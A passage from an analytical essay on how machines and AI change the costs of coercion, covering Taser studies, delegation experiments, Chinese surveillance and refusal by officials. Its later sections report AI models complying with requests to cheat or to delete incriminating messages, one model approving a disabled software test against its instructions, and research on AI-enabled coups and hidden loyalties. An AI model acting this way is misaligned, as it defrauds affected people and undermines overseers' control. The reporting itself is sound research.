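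That could explain much of the 48%, and some of the 19% if colleagues went along to the same calls. It does not easily explain the 23% rise across the force. Tasers were assigned to shifts at random, so shifts with and without them should have had about the same number of dangerous calls, and sending different officers to those calls would not by itself raise the total. The objection would explain the rise only if Taser shifts also took dangerous calls that someone outside the trial would normally have handled.

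Another explanation, which fits the idea of a lower threshold, is that officers may have felt safer with a Taser nearby and become quicker to grab or handcuff people. This would account for the extra force used by colleagues who had no Taser. Barak Ariel, who led the study, argues against this explanation because suspects' injuries and complaints did not rise. But there were only 14 complaints, five on Taser shifts and nine on the others, which is too few to tell.

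The researchers suggest hiding the Tasers to avoid provoking people. This would also help to distinguish between the explanations for officers' greater use of force. Force should fall when the Tasers are hidden if suspects are reacting to the sight of them, but stay high if officers use more force because they feel safer.

The federation also points out that 85% of Taser incidents nationally end when the officer aims the red laser dot at the person, without firing. Someone who complies at that point avoids a painful shock, but the officer has still coerced them.

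### Chicago before and after retraining

Chicago provides better evidence on whether a safer weapon replaces other kinds of force. Until March 2010, its police department gave Tasers only to sergeants and field training officers. The department then issued about 400 to patrol officers, aiming for one in every car. Ba and Grogger compared the change in force among patrol officers with the change among the sergeants and training officers, who had Tasers throughout. The table gives average monthly incidents per 100 officers.

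| | Before March 2010 | March 2010 to August 2012 | From September 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol officers, all force | 2.59 | 3.12 | 2.63 |
| Patrol officers, Taser | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Patrol officers, firearm | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Sergeants and trainers, all force | 1.62 | 1.87 | 2.03 |
| Sergeants and trainers, Taser | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

At first, patrol officers mostly used the Taser in addition to other force rather than in place of it. After accounting for the rise among sergeants, Ba and Grogger estimate that total force rose by just over 10%. For every 100 extra Taser incidents, there were about 45 fewer incidents of other kinds, a net increase of about 55.

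This estimate is uncertain. If Tasers had no effect, a change this large in either direction would still turn up by chance up to one time in ten. The result also depends on the assumption that, without Tasers, patrol officers' use of force would have risen by the same amount as the sergeants' did. If it would have risen by the same percentage, the effect shrinks to about 4%. Ba and Grogger prefer the first assumption because it fits the years before 2010 better.

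The records may also exaggerate the increase. Officers had to report every use of a Taser, but they had to report holding someone down or using a painful grip on a passive person only if that person was hurt or claimed to be. When a Taser replaced an unreported hold, the data would show a new incident, even though officers had switched to a harsher kind of force rather than used force more often.

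In late 2012 the department bought a new model and retrained its officers. Patrol officers' use of Tasers then fell by about half, and Ba and Grogger estimate that having Tasers now reduced total force by 14%. That figure comes from comparing patrol officers, who used force about as often as they had before 2010, with sergeants, who used it more (see table). It is therefore a real reduction only if patrol officers' use of force would otherwise have risen too.

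Still, patrol officers used the Taser far less after retraining, and the theory suggests the training may have made them expect more blame for each use. Since 2009, Chicago's oversight agency had investigated Taser incidents only if they involved serious injury, death, a child or someone aged 65 or over, so officers had little reason to expect blame. The manufacturer's newer training materials warned about the weapon's medical risks and officers' own legal liability for excessive force. Ba and Grogger could not separate the effect of the training from that of the new model, because everyone was retrained and got the new model at the same time.

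Officers benefited more clearly than the people they arrested. An officer's chance of injury in an incident initially fell by 6.5 percentage points from 32%, and the number of injured officers fell significantly after the retraining. Neither the rate nor the number of civilian injuries changed significantly. To a police department, this looks like a success because fewer of its officers were injured.

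Ba and Grogger found no significant fall in the use of firearms. But shootings are so rare that the estimate for the period after retraining is consistent with anything from a drop of more than three-quarters to a rise of about a fifth. Two other studies suggest that stun guns can replace firearms. In a training exercise that Ba and Grogger describe, 17 of 32 officers without Tasers drew or fired their guns at a potentially lethal attacker, compared with 7 of 32 officers with Tasers. PoliSciData's *Appeals Court Rulings on Tasers Linked to More Fatal Police Shootings* summarises a study of changes in how courts treat stun guns. If restrictive rulings do lead to more deaths, the likely reason is that officers who fear being sued over a Taser use a gun instead. But nobody in the exercise was in real danger, and a court ruling might change police behaviour in other ways.

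### What carries over to robots

London's result may not apply to robots at all, depending on why force increased, which the trial can't show. People may have become aggressive because they saw a weapon, and an unarmed robot like New York's should not provoke them in the same way. But if officers used more force because they felt safer, the result matters a great deal for robots, since a robot can protect officers better than a Taser does.

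Chicago is a closer match for an armed robot, because officers there used the new weapon much more. Chicago's first years with the weapon suggest that police who get a safer weapon will at first use it mostly in addition to other force, unless training or oversight makes them answer for each use. The evidence is moderate at best, since it comes from one city and the overall increase was barely distinguishable from chance.

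Evidence from stun guns may also understate how many shootings a robot could prevent. If a Taser fails, the officer is still within a few metres of someone dangerous and may have to fire a gun. A robot's operator can back it away or accept losing it, and wait. This advantage applies only when the suspect threatens the police, because a gunman shooting at bystanders has to be stopped quickly, wherever the officers are.

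Robots also take more time and effort to use than stun guns. An officer carries a Taser on the belt and can fire it in a second, but someone has to fetch a tactical robot, bring in a trained operator and often get a supervisor's approval. This makes a robot a poor way to cut an argument short, so "lazy cop syndrome" is unlikely while specialist units keep the machines for emergencies. A drone launched from a rooftop avoids most of the delay. The one in Fairfax County reached the man with the stick in under a minute, and if it had carried a Taser, its pilot could have fired it before any officer arrived to talk to him.

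## Experiments on reluctance and blame

Opponents of armed police robots fear that officers will find it easier to hurt someone they see on a screen. Police records can't settle this, because they show what officers did but not what held them back. Researchers can get closer to an answer in a laboratory by giving people the same decision with and without a machine.

A machine could weaken restraint in three ways. The person giving an order may feel less responsible for what follows, and the machine may carry out an order that an employee would have refused. Both would lower the reluctance part of c. Onlookers may also blame the person in charge less when a machine did the harm, which would lower the expected blame. Each of these could happen without the others, so each needs separate evidence.

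### Asking a machine to cheat

The best-known experiments are about cheating rather than coercion. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues showed participants ten die rolls on a screen and asked them to report each number. Participants earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a six earned 60.

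Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program do it, and instructed it in one of three ways.

| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Machine following rules | Wrote down which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Machine trained on examples | Chose data from an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest player | About 50% |
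| Machine with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The results were much the same whether participants had to use the machine or chose to. Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that people dislike seeing themselves as cheats, and someone who turns a dial towards profit can ask for more money without spelling out the lie. This does not explain why honesty also fell among people who wrote rules, since they had to spell out the lie. The researchers had not expected that drop.

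The figure for the dial probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have been honest 14% of the time. But the participants were not simply choosing at random, since between a third and a half of those who cheated chose maximum profit, at least roughly twice the share that random choice would produce. The main results also held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported rolls instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

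To compare machines with people, the researchers asked 390 participants to write instructions for both a chatbot and a human agent. About 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, and the rate did not differ significantly between the two agents. Vagueness in the instructions therefore seems to matter more than whether the agent is a machine. A manager who gives a human subordinate a vague target might feel the same relief, but the dial experiments did not test this because they had no human agent.

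### Whether the agent refuses

The researchers then gave the written instructions to 975 people and to GPT-4. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. When the instructions asked for full cheating, 42% of people complied, even though they could earn a bonus by doing so, while GPT-4 complied 93% of the time. The gap remained when the researchers gave people the instructions written for machines and gave GPT-4 the instructions written for people.

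A machine can therefore increase cheating even if nobody asks for more of it. About 15% of the instructions asked for full cheating. About 6% of all tasks would end in full cheating at the human rate of compliance, and about 14% would at GPT-4's rate.

In a second task, participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross as a tax. This time they did ask machines to cheat slightly more, intending them to declare 83% of the income on average, compared with 85% for human agents. When told to cheat fully, 26% of human agents and 61% of machine agents declared nothing.

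But people were no more likely than machines to refuse outright, as 35% of each group declared the full income. Another 39% of people declared part of it, compared with only 4% of machines, so many people followed the order only in part instead of refusing it. A similar tendency could matter in a welfare office, where a clerk who won't defy a rule may still look for a reason to be lenient.

Explicit prohibitions made the models less likely to cheat on request. Without them, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98%. The researchers tested a general reminder about honesty, a reminder that misreporting a roll is dishonest, and a flat ban: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They put each one either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's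 message. All six combinations made GPT-4 mostly honest. The three newer models still mostly cheated unless the ban came at the end of the user's message. Placed there, the ban cut the odds of compliance by about 99% in the die-roll task and 94% in the tax task. An institution that wants its machine to obey would have little reason to add such a ban.

### Newer models

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of either task on models from 2025 or 2026. Related tests suggest that the best models now refuse far more often, though others still obey.

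In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a fictional chief executive gives an AI agent illegal instructions, such as deleting incriminating messages. Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 complied in all ten runs, DeepSeek v3.2 in nine and Grok-4 in about half. OpenAI's o3 refused, while Claude Sonnet 4 objected or tried to warn employees or the authorities.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested more recent models as members of a team. The leading models passed at least 93% of the tests of resisting unsafe pressure and reporting misconduct, whereas open-weight models resisted pressure in 75% of tests. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the models judged that breaking a rule would do no harm. Claude Opus three times approved a colleague's decision to switch off a faulty software test, even though its instructions forbade changing the tests,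 but it refused every time when switching off a check could hurt someone.

Refusal also depends on what a request looks like. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), models failed to comply with 95% of requests involving violent crime but only 47% of those for specialised advice. An order to suspend a benefit claim looks more like office work than violent crime, so models may refuse it less often.

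### Ordering pain and killing at a distance

The die-roll task involves no physical harm. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) let participants earn €0.05 each time they ordered a real, mildly painful electric shock to another person's hand, which they watched on video. A person pressed the button in some rounds and a simple robot did in others. Both always obeyed, so any difference between the human and robot rounds had to come from the person giving the orders.

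Participants ordered almost the same number of shocks through the person as through the robot. In the first study, they ordered an average of 24.3 shocks out of a possible 60 through the person and 24.1 through the robot. In the second, the averages were 22.5 and 22.6. Participants rated their responsibility about the same in both conditions of the first study, but in the second they felt more responsible when they used the robot (86% compared with 76%).

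A human helper may make it easier to share responsibility than a robot does. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, found that people who order someone else to give a shock feel less like the author of the act. Replacing the subordinate with a robot might remove that excuse. The samples were small (38 and 48 people), but the averages were so close that a large effect is unlikely. The robot only pressed a button, however, and an AI agent that chose whom to shock could give people a better excuse.

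Physical absence may matter more than using a machine. The psychologist Abraham Rutchick asked students to test a machine that supposedly ground up ladybugs but was fake and killed none. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* reports that each of 317 students received ten ladybugs and was told to kill at least two. Students who ran the machine by video from another room chose to kill more than those who sat two feet from it.

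Believing that the machine was much farther away made no significant difference. Students who killed more also reported fewer negative emotions, according to CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017). They may have got used to killing, or minded it less from the start.

Every student used the same machine, so the experiment tested the effect of distance rather than delegation. It is more relevant to a drone pilot or the operator of a police robot than to a clerk who never meets the people who receive debt notices. In *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation*, Nagel and Waldmann found across five experiments that distance alone did not change how obliged people felt to help a stranger, though failing to help someone is different from hurting them.

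### The demand for AI delegates

People might also use a machine to avoid a painful decision. In *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026), a study from Karlsruhe in Germany, participants could choose between donating a mosquito net for one child and vitamin A for seven children, or delegate the choice. Among 800 people, mostly students, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75% when it was another participant. In larger samples from Germany and the United States, the corresponding figures were 27.8% and 18.3%.

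The researchers think that AI helps people shed responsibility. People delegated to AI more often when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical (29.7% versus 25.9%), but they delegated to a person less often (15.9% versus 20.7%). People who could delegate to an AI also rated its moral ability slightly higher when the donation was real, perhaps to justify handing over the decision.

Participants' own explanations fit this less well. In the student sample, 44% of those who chose the AI said it would decide better, and only 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. Among those who chose a person, 44% mentioned responsibility. People may not recognise or admit that they want to hand over responsibility, so these answers don't rule out that motive.

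The donation task is also far from coercion, because both options help children. In a version closer to causing harm, participants chose which of two donations to destroy, and they were no more likely to delegate to the AI than in the original task. Hüholt and Szech also describe a study of an imagined layoff decision, in which people deciding for themselves were keener to delegate to AI than people deciding for others. A manager who dismisses staff for a firm belongs to the less keen group, although in interviews people said the main reason to delegate was relief from responsibility. In another study they cite, people felt about as responsible when teamed with a machine as with a person.

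### What onlookers punish

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested whether delegating to a machine protects people from blame. Its 149 participants solved puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine a stranger's pay. The delegate was either another participant or an equally accurate algorithm. The stranger could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units (€4).

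After a failure, strangers still gave a small reward on average. People who had relied on the machine received 13.0 units, compared with 8.5 for people whose own answers had failed, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Delegating to a person made almost no difference (8.3 units compared with 7.3).

Feier and colleagues conclude that machines can help people avoid punishment, but the evidence is weak. Machines protect people better than human delegates do only if the two gaps (4.4 and 1.0 units) really differ. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 20% of the time. Participants also did not exploit the leniency. They did not delegate to the machine (56% of the time) significantly more often than to a person (46%).

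Earlier work by Gogoll and Uhl points the other way. They found that people strongly avoided giving an algorithm a task that affected someone else's money, and that onlookers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine than for delegating to a person.

Advice to act selfishly seems to reduce punishment by about the same amount whether it comes from a machine or a person. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), 633 evaluators judged people who could keep 100 points or keep 60 and give 40 to charity. Evaluators could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point they spent took three from the other person. On average, they spent 5.41 points punishing selfish people who had received no advice, 4.35 when a human had advised the selfish choice, and 4.33 when an AI had.

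Any difference between the two advisers is probably smaller than about a third of a point, which is much stronger evidence of no effect than a small study could give. Evaluators even held selfish people who had followed an AI's advice more responsible. But someone who takes advice still makes the decision, whereas Feier's participants handed over the task. An official who approves a machine's recommendation resembles Leib's advice-takers, and so may get no more protection from blame than one who follows a colleague's advice.

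### From cheating to coercion

People who refuse to cheat in the die-roll task are following the rules, whereas an employee who refuses to stop someone's benefit is often breaking them and may lose the job. People therefore probably refuse lawful coercion less often than they refuse to cheat, which leaves less refusal for delegation to a machine to remove.

The shock experiments support this. When the experimenter ordered participants to pass on a command to give a shock, they sent 82% as many shocks as ordered in the first study and 92% in the second. In each study, ten people refused at least some of these orders out of concern for the victim. A perfectly obedient machine could raise these rates only a little. The history of soldiers and officials who refused orders suggests that harsher orders might meet more resistance.

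An institution can also get around a refusal by asking someone else. If 42% of employees would comply, a manager has to ask 2.4 people on average to find one who will, assuming they decide independently. At GPT-4's compliance rate of 93%, the average falls to 1.1 attempts. The difference is a minor inconvenience in a single case but could become a large burden over thousands.

Institutions also spread blame without machines. Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations*, asked 1,002 people how much punishment someone deserved for causing a death, either alone or with others. Participants assigned less punishment to each member of a group than to someone acting alone, whether the death was deliberate or accidental. In an office where a manager, a lawyer and a caseworker already share a decision, adding a machine may reduce each person's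 blame less than it would for someone deciding alone.

A model that refuses to cheat may still be willing to coerce. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked 18 versions of language models to help users get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. In 57.5% of cases, the models engaged with the reasons against the rule but still declined to help. They were not asked to enforce such rules, but a model that defers to rules in this way might well enforce them.

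The dial experiments may be more relevant to future AI agents than to the systems used so far. Robodebt's software followed a fixed rule, so officials had to specify that it would average people's incomes, and lawyers could object to that method. An official could instead tell an AI agent to recover as much overpaid money as possible and let it choose the method. That is closer to turning a dial towards profit, and it would be harder to prove afterwards that anyone had asked for false debts.

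Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people delegate punishment itself. Researchers could adapt Leib and colleagues' task by having some evaluators set a punishment policy for a machine and others set one for a person. They could also include innocent people among the accused and have several evaluators share each decision under a written procedure. The number and size of the punishments would show whether people punish more readily through a machine and whether they take less care to spare the innocent.

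## Surveillance, repression and officials who can refuse

If one employee refuses an order, a manager can usually find another who will carry it out, but a government that wants to control a whole population needs thousands of people to cooperate. Some of them find the targets by following suspects, reading mail or recruiting informers. Others make arrests, guard prisons or face crowds, and any of them may refuse, delay or talk to a journalist. In the model, the difficulty of finding targets limits M and adds to the money part of c, while the chance of refusal adds to reluctance and expected blame. Machines already do much of the work of finding targets, but it is less certain that they can replace the people who might refuse.

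### Finding opponents in China

A dictator rarely knows who the radical opponents are, because people who fear prison hide what they think. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that the dictator therefore keeps the peace by spending on welfare for everyone, which satisfies moderate critics and leaves radicals with few followers. Once the dictator can identify the radicals, arresting them is cheaper, so better surveillance should bring more arrests and less welfare.

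China's Golden Shield Project offered a way to test this. Its first phase linked population databases to ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner books a ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the trip. About 40 prefectures (groups of counties) had completed this phase by 2005, and about 280 completed it later. A second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties, in three waves between 2008 and 2012.

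Xu compared how spending and arrests changed in places with and without the systems. The figures for political prisoners come from a US congressional commission's database, which had 4,531 usable detentions between 2006 and 2017.

| Effect of surveillance | Comparing changes over time | Adjusting for the previous year's level |
|---|---|---|
| Local spending on police, prosecutors and courts | +11.6% | +3.6% |
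| New political prisoners per county per year | +0.095 | +0.084 |
| The same, without Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing | +0.109 | +0.042 |

The estimates in the last column allow for the possibility that counties got the systems because they were already becoming more repressive. The two methods tend to err in opposite directions, so the true effect probably lies between their estimates. The average county had 0.13 new political prisoners a year, and Xu describes the increase as almost a doubling. That is only about 63 more recorded prisoners a year across all the pilot counties, although many detentions surely never reached the database.

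The central government paid for most of the system's first phase, so local security budgets rose mainly because of other police and court spending. Although police could find people more cheaply, they spent more on them overall. Welfare spending grew more slowly in counties with the system. The shortfall in spending on welfare and other public services was about 60% larger than the extra security spending, so diverting money to security can't explain all of it.

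More arrests could mean that the police found more committed opponents or that they began arresting people for less. To check the second possibility, Xu repeated the analysis without arrests for online activity, about 11% of the total, and the effect remained large. Arrests for online activity therefore don't explain the increase, but the police might still have lowered their threshold for other conduct. Ruling that out would require a record of how serious each prisoner's opposition was. For now, the study is better evidence of expansion through a larger M than of a lower threshold.

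By 2017 police in the pilot counties were arresting no more activists than police in the others. They may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or dissidents may have learned to hide. Xu had no data that could distinguish these explanations.

### Facial recognition and protest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 news reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts for facial recognition. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation), police and other security agencies there signed 0.2 standard deviations more contracts in the next quarter.

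Agencies might have been buying the software anyway in places where they expected trouble. The researchers therefore isolated the unrest they could attribute to the weather, which affects whether people turn out on a given day but has no obvious connection with a police department's plans. This unrest had an even larger effect on purchases, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

The software also seems to reduce unrest. In prefectures whose security agencies had bought one standard deviation more of it, weather that favoured protest raised unrest by about a quarter less. The reduction was about half where the agencies had also bought cameras. Cameras alone made no clear difference. Neither did facial recognition bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools, which suggests that the result comes from policing rather than from modern local government in general. The evidence for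 the reduction of a quarter is only moderately strong, since chance would produce an estimate that large about 5% of the time if the software had no effect.

Beraja and colleagues counted protests but not arrests, so unrest may have fallen either because police detained organisers in advance or because people were afraid to turn out. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper presented in August 2026, argues that research on this question conflicts partly because it treats all digital surveillance as one thing. Visible cameras make people restrain themselves, whereas identification by algorithm helps the authorities intervene. In earlier cases deterrence was a benefit of using machines, because fewer people drove dangerously, but it is part of the harm when the offence is peaceful protest.

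Security agencies that bought facial recognition hired fewer police over the following year and assigned a larger share of recruits to desk jobs rather than patrols. This is rare direct evidence that a machine reduces the number of people a state needs for coercion. However, it covers only new recruits, and China still employs a great many people to watch others. The political scientist Minxin Pei, whom Cheung (2024) interviewed for *Surveillance State*, argues that the regime's control depends less on facial recognition and GPS tracking than on its human organisation. Beraja and colleagues describe AI as one component of China's capacity to coerce, which is consistent with Pei's view.

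### Does targeting replace mass violence?

A government that knows which people it wants to arrest has less need to shell a neighbourhood or shoot into a crowd. Precise surveillance could make repression milder overall, even if it produces more arrests.

Syria's civil war provides the most detailed evidence. In *Repression Technology*, Gohdes (2020) compared the government's control of the internet with its use of violence in different parts of the country. Her later book, summarised in a 2024 CPH Tech Policy Brief, covers killings from 2011 to 2015. Where the government left the internet on and monitored it, its violence tended to be targeted, while more of the violence was indiscriminate where it slowed or cut the connection. Digital surveillance mattered less where the regime had its own people on the ground, which suggests that the surveillance took the place of local informers. Gohdes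 notes that informers must be trustworthy and take years to recruit.

But these findings don't show that the internet made the Syrian government less violent. The government timed internet shutdowns to coincide with military offensives, so a decision to attack an area could explain both the shutdown and the indiscriminate killing. Iran also shut down the internet during mass protests in November 2019, while its security forces were killing protesters. A government that can identify individuals can still use mass violence, and the Syrian government used both targeted and mass violence.

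Over a longer period, surveillance does seem able to replace mass repression. Xu describes research by Martin Dimitrov and Joseph Sassoon on communist Bulgaria, where the security service switched from mass repression to surveillance and selective arrests once it had collected detailed information about citizens, using files and informers long before facial recognition existed. Xu's evidence from present-day China is that targeted arrests replaced welfare spending rather than mass violence, which stable dictatorships seldom use from day to day. Surveillance may therefore save lives under a regime that would otherwise kill indiscriminately, but increase coercion under one that would otherwise have tried to buy support.

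### A search of 1.3 million students

Democracies can search for targets in bulk too. In March 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began checking foreign students against the National Crime Information Center, a federal database of people's contacts with the police. AIP's *Student Criminal Alien Initiative* reports that the government compared 1.3 million student records, found about 16,000 matches, and removed false ones to leave about 6,400. The government then terminated thousands of records in SEVIS, the system that tracks whether foreign students are in the country legally.

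An official testified that 10 to 20 employees did the work with spreadsheets, according to KVIA. If looking up one student by hand took five minutes, one person would need about 54 years to check them all. The search had come to require very little labor, even without AI.

Many of the matches were trivial. Michigan Public's *Minor infractions lead to big problems for international students* (2025) reports that they included traffic offences and charges that police or courts had dropped. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, a student suspected that the "criminal record" in her notice was a shoplifting charge dismissed two years earlier. The notice did not identify the charge, and she had no chance to respond before the termination. As with Robodebt, officials treated a match between records as proof and left the person affected to work out what the match referred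 to.

People did review the lists, but the State Department took about fifteen minutes to decide that ICE should terminate every record on the lists it had received, according to Reason's report on a ruling by Judge Jeffrey White. A government lawyer said the department had ordered the termination of 3,000 students' records, which works out to 0.3 seconds per student. At the *Patel v. Lyons evidentiary hearing* (2025), another judge summarised the correspondence as two emails, "here are the people" and "get rid of them all".

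The courts provided the check that officials had not. Students sued across the country, and many judges found they were likely to win. In late April the government announced that it would restore the records. "They got tired of losing," a lawyer for some of the students told Michigan Public. In May, White went further and barred the government from arresting students or ending their legal status on these grounds while the case continued.

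This is stronger evidence of a lower threshold than the Chinese studies offer, because the seriousness of the cases is partly known. Officials are unlikely to have assigned investigators to find students with old speeding tickets. But the government probably also valued each case more than before, since the Migration Policy Institute places the search within a wider effort to increase deportations.

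In an earlier case that Xu recounts, Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office in 2004, and used simple software to distribute their names throughout the bureaucracy. Afterwards the voters' earnings fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. The list took effect through many separate officials and employers, some of whom presumably did not act on it. The American search needed only a small team with access to a central database, so few people were in a position to object.

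### When people refuse

Refusal to carry out orders has occasionally brought down governments. In Petrograd on 11 March 1917, soldiers of the Volynsky Regiment fired on demonstrators and killed dozens. The next morning the same soldiers refused to go out again. They killed their commander and persuaded neighbouring regiments to join them, and Tsar Nicholas II abdicated three days later.

Officials helped defeat a coup in Germany in March 1920. Right-wing troops seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor, but senior civil servants would not take his orders and the central bank would not give him money. Kapp gave up within days, though a general strike that shut down the city at the same time also contributed.

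A government can also work around a refusal. In May 1989 the general commanding China's 38th Group Army refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, and soldiers cleared the city by force a few weeks later.

The best-known statistics come from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's 2011 book *Why Civil Resistance Works*, which covers 323 campaigns to overthrow governments or win independence between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Success was much more likely when soldiers or police changed sides. But it is hard to tell whether the defections caused the success. Soldiers have good reason to defect when they expect the government to fall, and very large protests may produce both defections and victory. Chenoweth later found that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 2010s. Better surveillance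 could be one reason, but the campaigns had also become smaller.

Leaks require far less courage than mutiny, and one is enough to expose a secret operation. Suppose each person who knows about it has a one in 1,000 chance of telling a journalist, independently of the others. With n people, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of at least one leak is more than 99% for an operation that needs 5,000 people and 2% for one that needs 20. The exact figures are unreliable because real employees influence one another, but a small team makes secrecy much easier. A government that expects to keep an operation secret also expects less blame for it.

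### The argument that AI removes this check

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states serve their people partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff government offices and fill the army. A government that treats the population too badly harms the families of its own soldiers and police, and those soldiers and police can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse particular orders. AI that did this work would weaken both restraints, and it would not form a rival centre of power or object on grounds of conscience.

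A government with oil revenue depends less on taxes, so it has less reason to give taxpayers a say. A government that got its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines would depend on citizens even less. This could happen without anyone planning it, as each ministry automated to save money or to keep up with a foreign rival. Elections might continue while votes mattered less and less.

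Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, worry about people who deliberately plan to seize power. Even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants, according to the paper's online summary, but a head of state, a general or the leader of an AI company with enough capable AI systems might no longer need them. Davidson and colleagues also warn that someone could build hidden loyalties into AI systems that others come to depend on, and that a few people could get exclusive use of the most powerful systems.

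In the model, replacing soldiers with a machine would remove both their reluctance and the danger that they turn on the dictator. Xu suggests that the danger of security forces turning on their ruler is one reason modern dictatorships seldom build a secret police on the scale of East Germany's Stasi. Digital surveillance gives a ruler some of the information such a force would collect, while relying on fewer armed people.

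Both papers make forecasts. No state has yet automated its security forces enough that mass refusal would not matter. The drop in Chinese police hiring is a small step in that direction, and autonomous weapons would be a much larger one. Whether refusal still mattered would depend heavily on how many people an automated force needed and how much they knew about what it was doing.

### Discretion that protects abuse

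Officials who can refuse a bad order can also refuse a good one. In September 1957, the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower put the Guard under federal command and sent paratroopers to escort the students inside. The students' safety depended on soldiers obeying orders regardless of their views on integration. Discretion also allows police officers to ignore a colleague's violence and officials to deliberately lose complaints about it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves expect that automated government might have less petty corruption.

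This is a good reason not to treat every loss of discretion as a loss of restraint. It is a weaker answer to the fear of tyranny, because consistency helps most in everyday cases, where the rules are reasonable and officials bend them for friends or against people they dislike, while refusal matters most when the order itself is monstrous. Eisenhower's order in Little Rock also worked with human soldiers, because he chose a disciplined unit and had the law on his side.

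Laboratory evidence also suggests that ordinary refusal is uncommon, since most participants ordered to pass on electric shocks did so. AI might therefore remove a check that seldom operates, but the stakes can be very high when it does.

### Maintainers and suppliers

Machines need people to build, repair and power them, and these people could refuse instead of the officers. An engineer who keeps a surveillance system running is harder to replace than a police recruit. However, engineers are fewer than the officers they replace, and they see less of what happens to the people targeted. Someone who maintains a database may never learn what a particular search was for, while the soldiers in Petrograd had watched people die.

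A company that refuses to sell to a government can have more influence than any of its employees, but only if the government has no other supplier. Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies, of which 1,095 had won at least one public security contract. If one had withdrawn, its competitors could have taken over the work.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. This makes it harder for one company to stage a coup using AI that is secretly loyal to it. But it also makes it easier for a government to replace a supplier that objects, so companies have less power to resist a coup by the state.

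### Models that refuse

If AI replaces the people who carry out orders, the AI could refuse in their place. Anthropic adopted this idea in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. The company says that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed "many hands", and asks Claude to think of itself as one of those hands. It wants Claude to refuse to help with such seizures, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even when the request comes from Anthropic.

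Copies of one model tend to make the same decision, so nearly all of them may refuse an order or nearly all may obey it. By contrast, if each of 1,000 soldiers has a 10% chance of refusing, about 100 will refuse and the rest may still carry out the order. A well-trained model could therefore, in principle, stop an operation that a few brave soldiers could not. But anyone who can retrain the model can remove the refusal from every copy at once, which is not possible with an army.

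Anthropic has also limited what Claude may do when it objects. Claude may decline openly, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or resist legitimate efforts to correct it or shut it down. The reason is sound, because an AI that fought its overseers whenever it thought they were wrong would be dangerous if its judgement were bad. But this also means that Claude will keep refusing only as long as the people who control its training allow it to. The constitution covers Anthropic's general models, and Anthropic has said that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

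A model must also recognise the larger operation its task belongs to. In the student search, an AI agent would have been asked to compare two lists of names, which is ordinary office work. The agent might have objected at the next stage, if its instructions required it to find out how each charge had ended before terminating a record. Splitting the job among several agents would make its purpose harder for any of them to recognise.

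Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a different standard in their 2025 article *Law-Following AI*. They want developers to build AI agents that refuse to break the law even when their users order them to, and they consider this especially important for agents that work for governments. They fear AI "henchmen" that would loyally serve whoever is in charge, regardless of the law. One advantage of a legal standard is that legislators and courts, rather than a company, decide most of its content.

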